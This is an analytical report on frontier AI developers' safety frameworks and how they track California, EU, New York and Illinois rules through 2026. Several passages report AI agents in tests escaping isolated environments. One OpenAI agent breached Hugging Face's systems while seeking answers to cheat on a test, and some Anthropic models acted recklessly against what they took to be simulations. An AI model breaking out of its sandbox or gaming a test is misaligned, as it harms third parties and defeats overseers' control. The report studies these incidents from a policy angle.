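| xAI, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

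The two frameworks published just before California's effective date did not list manipulation as a main risk, but all three that signatories of the Code published from February to June 2026 did. Meta, which had refused to sign, added loss of control but not manipulation. This fits the idea that SB 53 influenced the earlier documents and the Code the later ones. However, the sample is small, and Google had already added manipulation in September 2025.

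xAI provides the clearest example because it revised the same framework twice. Its December version names California's law and divides the risks into malicious use and loss of control. In the June version, xAI (2026) adds manipulation, credits the EU Code for its terminology and no longer mentions SB 53, although the California duties still apply.

The June revision also replaced specific limits with general language. Its section on accepting risk refers to "risk tiers" and "appropriate safety margins", but no longer gives the one-in-20 limit for restricted questions or the limit for dishonest answers. The revised framework covers more risks but gives outsiders less to measure. Concern about liability could explain the change, though xAI may also have decided that the old benchmarks were no longer useful.

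### Why did OpenAI publish in May 2026?

OpenAI named two laws when it published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, but the date does not closely match either law's timetable. SB 53 had taken effect almost five months earlier, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers 66 days later. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the Illinois House unanimously passed its bill on AI audits on 27 May, but acknowledges that the timing may have been a coincidence.

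The text reflects both laws that OpenAI named. Its definition of loss of control comes from SB 53 and includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The yearly review and the 30-day deadline for publishing changes also match SB 53. The EU side is the source of harmful manipulation, the "similarly safe or safer" test for new models, and a check every six months on whether reports about the most capable models need updating.

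California's law can explain why OpenAI needed a legal framework, but the approach of EU enforcement better explains why it waited until late May to publish a separate one. OpenAI used the document as the public summary of the safety framework it must keep under the Code, and gave its Irish subsidiary a formal role. A provider would want to finish this work before the AI Office could demand documents, and nine weeks is a reasonable margin.

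The Illinois vote is a much weaker explanation. OpenAI could hardly have written and approved a 20-page framework overnight, and the document does not mention Illinois or promise the yearly independent audits in the bill. OpenAI might still have finished the document earlier and timed its publication to the vote, but no public statement by the company supports this.

Federal politics may also have affected the timing. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI and other developers had been expecting an executive order to set up voluntary government reviews of new models. President Trump dropped the order on the day he was due to sign it, just before Memorial Day (25 May). OpenAI may have wanted to show that it already had safety procedures, but the framework would have been useful for California and the EU whether or not Trump signed the order.

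Competition is another possible explanation. By late May, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google had all published new or revised frameworks within the previous eight and a half months. OpenAI and Amazon were the only large developers that had not done so since shortly before SB 53 became law. OpenAI also had the February complaint to consider. A new model is a less likely explanation, since the announcement did not mention one.

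This case shows a weakness in counting documents published near deadlines. A count of documents published in the 14 days before each effective or enforcement date would miss the framework, and a 60-day window before the EU's enforcement date would miss it by six days. Adding state legislatures' votes to the list of dates would make the framework count as close to the Illinois vote, although Illinois is the only one of the three places that the document does not mention.

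SB 53 and the EU Code together most likely led OpenAI to write the document, and the coming enforcement date in Europe probably influenced when it appeared. The evidence that the two laws prompted the document is strong, because OpenAI named both and used their terms. The evidence that the enforcement date mattered is the document's timing and the EU material in the text.

### Preparing for New York and Illinois

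By early December 2026, no major developer appeared to have published a separate framework for New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, although both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Microsoft is the only one known to have named the RAISE Act in its framework, which promises early screening for dangerous capabilities in any model the law covers. Microsoft added this promise in February 2026, more than ten months before the law takes effect and before Governor Hochul had signed the final version.

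Other developers may not need to change much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state laws that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice. The RAISE Act also shares its ten framework topics with SB 53. OpenAI writes that its framework covers "various frontier AI laws". Both OpenAI and xAI promise to report incidents within the required deadlines but don't give a number of hours, so their wording would already cover New York's 72-hour limit.

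New York's RAISE Act demands more detail, so several developers could still have to change their current frameworks. OpenAI has no thresholds for manipulation, and Microsoft has none for manipulation or loss of control. The missing manipulation thresholds may matter less if New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes manipulation, as California's does, but developers have less room to be vague about loss of control.

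Illinois gives developers less reason to publish now because its framework and audit duties do not start until January 2028. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, similar to those Illinois will require. However, Governor Pritzker signed the bill only in the month that the institute published its index, so the law may have had little influence on the commitment.

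Developers may also publish shortly before the deadline. Anthropic released its California framework 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI released its framework two days before. If they follow the same timetable for New York, new versions of their frameworks will appear between 19 and 30 December 2026. Developers file the new disclosure statements with the state, so the public may not see them immediately.

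If a developer revised its framework in late December, it would be hard to tell whether New York's law had influenced the revision, because the first yearly reviews under California's SB 53 are due at about the same time. OpenAI has promised to complete its own review by 1 January 2027. An analyst would have to look for changes that California does not require, such as a 72-hour reporting deadline or fuller descriptions of topics the old version already covered.

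## Did behaviour change when the EU gained power to fine in August 2026?

Several large developers published their first training-data summaries in the months before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. The duty to publish had already applied for a year. The date did not change who supported the Code of Practice. Meta still had not signed it, and xAI had still signed only the safety chapter.

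For general-purpose models, the duties stayed the same on 2 August, so comparing behaviour before and after that date comes close to isolating the effect of penalties. There had also been little independent supervision in the preceding year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of scientists until it had full powers. But the panel had only "recently held its first meeting" by 30 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

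The test is imperfect because other things changed at about the same time. The Commission's promise to be lenient with signatories expired on the day the power to fine began, and separate rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect that day too. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, which made scrutiny more likely.

### From promises to documents

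In the summer of 2025, most large developers announced whether they would sign the Code. A year later, they were publishing documents that the Act requires.

| Developer | June and July 2025 | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Promised to sign the Code | Training-data summaries, a longer compliance page and a statement on the EU codes |
| Anthropic | Promised to sign | First known training-data summaries, found between mid-July and 7 August |
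| Google | Promised to sign, with objections | First known summary, published between January and mid-July |
| Mistral AI | Promised to sign | First known summary, found between mid-July and 7 August |
| Meta | Refused to sign | Summary for Muse Image and a second version for Muse Spark |
| xAI | Promised to sign the safety chapter | Revised safety framework and first known summary |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came out a few days too early for the table.

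The summaries changed fastest in the last few weeks. In mid-July, Maynard counted summaries for 11 models from seven providers, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, researchers had found summaries from all three. Some may have been online earlier but missed, because they were hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's on pages separate from the models' other documentation, and had to follow several links to a general help page to reach OpenAI's.

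Given those locations, legal duty, backed by the coming fines, is a better explanation for the summaries than concern about reputation. The developers may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since the lab's researchers had presented their paper on missing summaries at a conference in June. But a company that wanted credit for openness would have put its summary where people could find it. A summary that is hard to find does little for a company's reputation, though it lets the company tell a regulator that it has published one.

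The Commission had also asked some developers informally about copyright before August. Those questions could have prompted some of the summaries, but companies had a stronger reason to answer because the Commission would soon have formal powers.

### OpenAI's account of its own compliance

In early June, OpenAI's help page on the AI Act consisted of a few links and an email address. By 31 July, OpenAI had added its training-data summaries, a section on marking AI-generated content, and a form for requesting model documentation or complaining about copyright. The company seems to have rushed, because the page still had a placeholder where a link to its new statement should have been.

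OpenAI published that statement, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), on the same day. In it, OpenAI describes how its practices support the Code, citing its system cards, its two frameworks, its work with outside testers and government institutes, and its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave.

Little of this was new. OpenAI had already pointed to its outside testers and the Model Spec when it announced in 2025 that it would sign the Code. The main addition was the Frontier Governance Framework, then two months old. OpenAI's most concrete new plans were for marking AI-generated content. In the statement's cybersecurity section, OpenAI does not mention that its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face that month.

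The statement is therefore better evidence that OpenAI wanted to look ready for enforcement than that it changed how it tests or secures its models. No other large developer appears to have published a similar statement around the enforcement date, although Microsoft and xAI had already cited the Code in their safety frameworks.

### Meta, xAI and the shorter list of signatories

In May 2026, Christoph expected Meta to face a clear choice between joining the Code and receiving more requests for information. The European Commission's list of signatories on 1 August does not include Meta, and shows that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had published its training-data summaries anyway, so it could reduce its risk of a fine without accepting the rest of the Code.

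The European Commission's list of signatories shrank from 28 in April, not counting xAI, to 21 by 1 August. Eight names had gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined.

The Commission gives no reason for the change. Leaving the Code would not have protected a small company from the fines it might have worried about, and the company would have lost the benefits of signing when they mattered most.

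More likely, the eight did not need the Code. None of them is a well-known provider of general-purpose models, so they or the Commission may have concluded that they did not belong on the list. They could also have left at any point between April and August, so the enforcement date may not have prompted their departure. Every large developer that had signed in 2025 was still on the list.

### The first requests for information

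The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He describes the office's approach before August as "very cooperative" and takes the requests as a sign that it now expected providers to have their documents ready.

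The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Those developers had to explain:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including through physical security
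- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

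Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier likewise said that the requests had mainly gone to companies outside the informal talks (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer could therefore postpone a formal request by cooperating informally, which may have encouraged some to talk to the office before August. Without the recipients' names, outsiders cannot check whether companies that had refused to sign the Code received more questions.

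It is also hard to tell how many recipients then published what was missing. The AI Accountability Lab's count of summaries has roughly doubled since early August, but the requests may explain only part of the rise.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Informal cooperation did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from public pressure by the Commission for long. On 11 September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

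By 12 October the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

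The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers, the Scientific Panel, on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

Both companies have replied to the Commission, but the replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission got fuller answers by using its formal powers than it had through the voluntary talks.

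On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No fine under the rules for general-purpose models had been reported by 6 December.

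The Act's research exemption is also an obstacle to a fine, because the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers disputed that reading in October. If the lawyers are right, the power to fine gives developers more reason to complete their paperwork than to secure their tests.

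### A small office with large fines

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other counts are close. Soares gives 38 for the AI safety team, plus 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole office. In June, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

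The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The research group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is more than the whole office employed in July. The office can also draw on a lead scientific adviser, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may bring it evidence that it lacks the staff to find.

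The office's first steps suited its size, because a written request takes few staff and leaves most of the work to the company, whereas evaluating a model requires specialists. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. The office's later focus on OpenAI and Anthropic follows that advice, though the incidents would probably have drawn its attention to them anyway.

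A small regulator can influence large companies if the maximum fine is high enough. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, even a 1% chance of the maximum fine is an expected cost of €15 million, far more than it should cost to complete a six-page form. But the copyright claims that a full list of scraped websites could invite may cost more than €15 million. This could explain why large developers published summaries before August but left out the domains.

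The chance of a fine also depends on politics. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. Developers could have hoped that such pressure would make the Commission more cautious, or equally have concluded from the Google case that it was willing to fine an American company despite the criticism.

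Four months without a fine is weak evidence of how the Commission will use its powers. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that platforms still took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating.

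### Marking AI-generated content

The rules on AI-generated content set a separate deadline. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and people who publish deepfakes professionally have generally had to label them. Providers must also build machine-readable marks into generated text, images, audio and video. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks.

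A separate voluntary code explains how to meet these duties. The Commission published a first list of more than 180 signatories on 30 July, three days before the rules took effect. The list for general-purpose models has 21, but these rules apply to far more organisations, including businesses that use AI made by others. So many signatures became public just before the effective date partly because the Commission published its official list then, as also happened with the first signings in 2025.

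OpenAI also supports this code. Its July statement described two methods of marking. Content Credentials record a file's origin in metadata, which can get lost when someone uploads or converts the file. SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, embeds a signal in the content itself and can survive when the metadata is lost. OpenAI was already using SynthID for images and said it was extending the watermark to audio. It planned to cover text as standards and tools matured.

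By early September, OpenAI's help page listed SynthID for audio as well as images, about three months before the grace period ended in December. OpenAI had announced the step before the rules took effect, so it was not a last-minute response to the deadline. It also had little reason to wait, since any new system it launched after 2 August had to mark its output from the start.

The September page did not list a watermark for text, although the marking duty covers text. No other large developer is known to have announced a new marking measure between August and the December deadline. Some may have finished earlier or made changes without announcing them, so the lack of announcements does not show that they missed the deadline.

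## Which safety changes did not follow the legal calendar?

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. None came out on a summit date, an effective date or an enforcement date, or in the 14 days before one. Developers also restricted a model, disclosed security incidents and paused training for reasons that had little to do with deadlines.

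### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog of every version and its date. The table compares those dates with the dates of the four summits and with the effective and enforcement dates of the EU and California rules. A major release here means any new Claude model except the small Haiku and Instant models.

| Version | Date | Main change | Nearest summit or legal date | Nearest major release |
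|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | 43 days before Bletchley | 63 days before Claude 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New thresholds; full evaluations at least every six months instead of three | 118 days before Paris | 7 days before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | 49 days after Paris | 35 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
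| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard | 80 days before the EU effective date | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; no general promise to pause | 5 days after the New Delhi pledges | 7 days after Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | 42 days after New Delhi | 5 days before Claude Mythos Preview |
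| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say for the company's oversight trust in outside reviews | 69 days after New Delhi | 13 days after Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | 68 days before the EU enforcement date | 2 days before Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised research threshold; new rules for risk reports | 25 days before the EU enforcement date | 8 days after Claude Sonnet 5 |

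The 15-day windows ending on each date cover about 9% of the period. If Anthropic had published on random days, an average of about 0.8 of the nine versions would have fallen inside them, with a 44% chance that none would. The publication dates therefore show no sign of clustering, but nine versions are too few to rule out a weak effect.

Seven of the nine versions came out within 14 days of a model release, but this is weak evidence that releases better explain the timing. Anthropic released models so often in 2026 that about four in five days between February and July were that close to a launch. Version 3.4, for example, came out between the launches of Sonnet 5, which *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (Axios, 2026) reported on 30 June, and Opus 5, which *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July.

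Anthropic's stated reasons for the changes are more informative than their dates. No entry in the changelog cites a law or a summit. For version 2.0, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and found, among other shortcomings, that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It then allowed more time between evaluations, arguing that the old interval led to rushed work. Anthropic issued version 3.1 in response to readers who had found two passages unclear.

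Version 3.4 came out a day or two after Illinois's governor signed the state's law on independent audits, and one of the version's five changes concerned outside reviewers. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the change only let several reviewers divide a report between them and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has the clearest link to a product. It changed the ASL-3 security standard, part of the safeguards required for more dangerous models, so that Anthropic no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. According to the essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger ASL-3 protections, eight days later.

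Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking the model than by stealing it. But the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it. The EU rules probably did not cause the change, because the Code of Practice published that July included insiders among the threats that signatories must, at a minimum, defend against.

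### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

| Framework | Date | Nearest summit or legal date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 1 | Late 2023 | Within about two months of Bletchley |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | 64 days after Paris |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 4 days before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 6 days before Paris |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 51 days after the EU effective date |
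| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 57 days after New Delhi |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI announced the second version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. It released its o3 model the next day, so the launch explains the update's timing better than a summit two months earlier does.

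Google DeepMind's timing matched the summits more closely. Two of the four versions listed in its *The Frontier Safety Framework* are dated in the week before a summit. If the dates were random, the chance of two or more falling in the 15-day windows would be about 4%. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) attributes version 2.0 to the risks of more advanced AI and the company's work with outside experts. The company also made Gemini 2.0 Pro available the day after it published version 2.0, so the Paris summit was not the only possible reason for the timing.

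Later versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework were released further from any legal deadline or effective date. Version 3.1 was the only one without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so publicity is an unlikely motive. SB 53 or the EU Code may still have influenced its content.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to raise its safeguards to a set standard, or pause if it could not do so in time.

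Anthropic's promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed a threshold or was about to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by state-backed hackers, are now recommendations for the industry.

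Anthropic also retained a promise to delay in two situations involving extremely capable models. It would delay if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if every relevant competitor could show that it had contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic's own safeguards were weaker. Version 3.0 also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and reports, every three to six months, on the overall risks of Anthropic's models.

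#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

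Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, the next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without a pause that might last years.

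Karnofsky also thought the promise made honest risk assessment harder. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so staff were under great pressure to find that it had not. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

Competition explains the direction of the change better than its timing. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, and Anthropic was not copying a rival that had just dropped a similar promise.

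That week the Pentagon was also threatening to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic removed limits on military use of its models. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the policy change was unrelated. The source is anonymous, but the long drafting period supports the claim.

#### The critics' reply

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was better for Anthropic to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but he still considers it a broken promise that people had relied on. He also rejects the idea that the new policy merely restates the old exception. That exception applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first.

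Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should be held accountable for making the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitment was binding. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much trust Anthropic should lose for dropping it.

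Williams and Freund first criticised the update but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and value the new risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises.

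#### Whether SB 53 played a part

SB 53 had been in force for 54 days when Anthropic published version 3.0. The law probably did not prompt the rewrite. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, about seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and his long account of the reasons for it does not mention a legal deadline.

SB 53 may still have influenced how Anthropic divided its promises between documents. A footnote in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy leaves the law's definitions and requirements to separate documents, such as the December compliance framework. But SB 53 gave Anthropic little reason to drop the promise to pause, because California could not directly penalize the company for breaking its voluntary policy.

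SB 53 may have had more influence on what replaced the promise. Williams and Freund note that the new risk reports contain much the same information as the summaries SB 53 requires developers to send to the state and the reports the EU Code requires. Anthropic may therefore have had to do much of the work for a public report anyway. But Karnofsky describes an earlier report on the ASL-3 safeguards as a useful exercise, and Anthropic wrote that report before California passed SB 53.

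### Safeguards prompted by what models could do

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, more than two months before the EU's effective date. It acted under a policy that set the conditions for doing so, because it could no longer make a good enough case that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of helping novices make biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence nine months later that the risk was high.

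Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, citing the model's ability to find flaws in software. It initially gave access to more than forty selected companies and organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The announcement came 96 days after SB 53 took effect and 117 days before EU enforcement was due to begin.

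No law required Anthropic to withhold the model from the public. Its voluntary policy had no threshold for hacking, since version 3.0 had removed the references to cyber operations six weeks earlier. Its compliance framework covered cyberattacks, so it may have required some safeguards, but Anthropic had written the framework itself, and SB 53 does not specify which models a developer must withhold.

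The announcement also brought Anthropic publicity, and some outside researchers doubted that Mythos was as exceptional as the company suggested. In one test, much smaller open models identified one of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. Still, Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its strongest model, more than a company would normally give up for publicity alone. Several unauthorized users reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement despite the restriction.

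In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, stayed restricted. Anthropic had said in May that a wider release depended on safeguards, so the timing suggests it was waiting for them to be ready.

Three days after the launch, the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. It restored general access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. Axios reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. These interventions changed how two developers released their models, on dates that no law had set in advance.

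### Disclosures after incidents in tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to cheat on the test. OpenAI later disclosed the intrusion publicly.

SB 53 reportedly did not require OpenAI to disclose the intrusion publicly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, explains that developers generally have to report unauthorized access or loss of control when it leads to injuries or damage. Lawyers could argue over whether the intrusion met that test, but even if it did, OpenAI would only have had to report it to the authorities. As a signatory of the EU Code, OpenAI had also promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI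 Office, but that commitment did not require public disclosure either.

OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent, however. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realized that its agent was responsible, according to a letter from 15 state attorneys general published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The incident could have become public without OpenAI, and a company in that position usually does better to disclose it first. Concern for its reputation may therefore explain the disclosure just as well as a commitment to openness does.

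Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reported four between 30 July and 9 September 2026, according to its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and ignored signs that the systems were real. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed an incident too.

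Anthropic's first disclosure came three days before the EU enforcement date, so a count of events near legal dates would include it. OpenAI's disclosure earlier that month is a more likely trigger than the legal date, because it gave other developers a reason to check their own tests. The later disclosures also continued for more than a month after the EU date.

#### The attorneys general

The 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. They asked the company to preserve its records of the intrusion and of earlier warning signs, to protect whistleblowers, and to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it had them under control. California, whose Attorney General enforces SB 53, was not among the 15 states.

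The letter does not mention SB 53. It says that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. These laws were already in force, so an incident can expose a developer to legal action at any time.

OpenAI's openness also had a downside for the company, because the attorneys general repeatedly quoted its own account of the incident when they listed the records they wanted. Developers may now hesitate to disclose incidents they could keep private, unless the law requires disclosure or protects companies that come forward.

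#### The work OpenAI paused

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only the lower "High" threshold, and Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*.

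On 18 August OpenAI announced several changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to both the intrusion and the Astra results. OpenAI tightened the isolation and network access of its test environments and the permissions in its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

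OpenAI had also paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security in place. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said publicly that the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said this while asking California to extend similar duties to other developers, so it had a reason to stress the burden. But the pause in its largest training run was probably more than a gesture.

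All this happened within three weeks of the date the EU gained the power to fine OpenAI, and the company may have wanted to show regulators that it was acting. But the EU date cannot explain why OpenAI chose these measures. The changes to test environments addressed the weakness that the intrusion exposed, and the pause on Astra followed its test results. The attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop certain hacking tests, but not to pause a training run.

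## Did the documents change what developers did?

Safety frameworks have changed how developers launch some models. OpenAI, for example, added safeguards against hacking to a model in February 2026 because its framework called for them. But xAI released a model that exceeded a limit the company had published a week earlier. Most frameworks also leave companies so much discretion that outsiders cannot tell whether they complied.

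### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies on METR's list against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, the non-profit that campaigned for active enforcement of the EU rules.

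A framework scored between 0% (no mention) and 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were predictable, because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best provision any rival had on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more than they did. The frameworks were weakest on:

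- **Unknown risks.** Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%.
- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for safeguards was 6%, because companies mostly described research they planned to do.
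- **Independent checks.** Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for these risks.

Grouping the scores by when each company first published a framework shows whether those written for the Paris summit were worse.

| First published | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul pledge of May 2024 | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
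| February 2025, around the Paris summit | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, Cohere 8% | 18% |
| By March 2025, exact date unclear | Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% | 12% |
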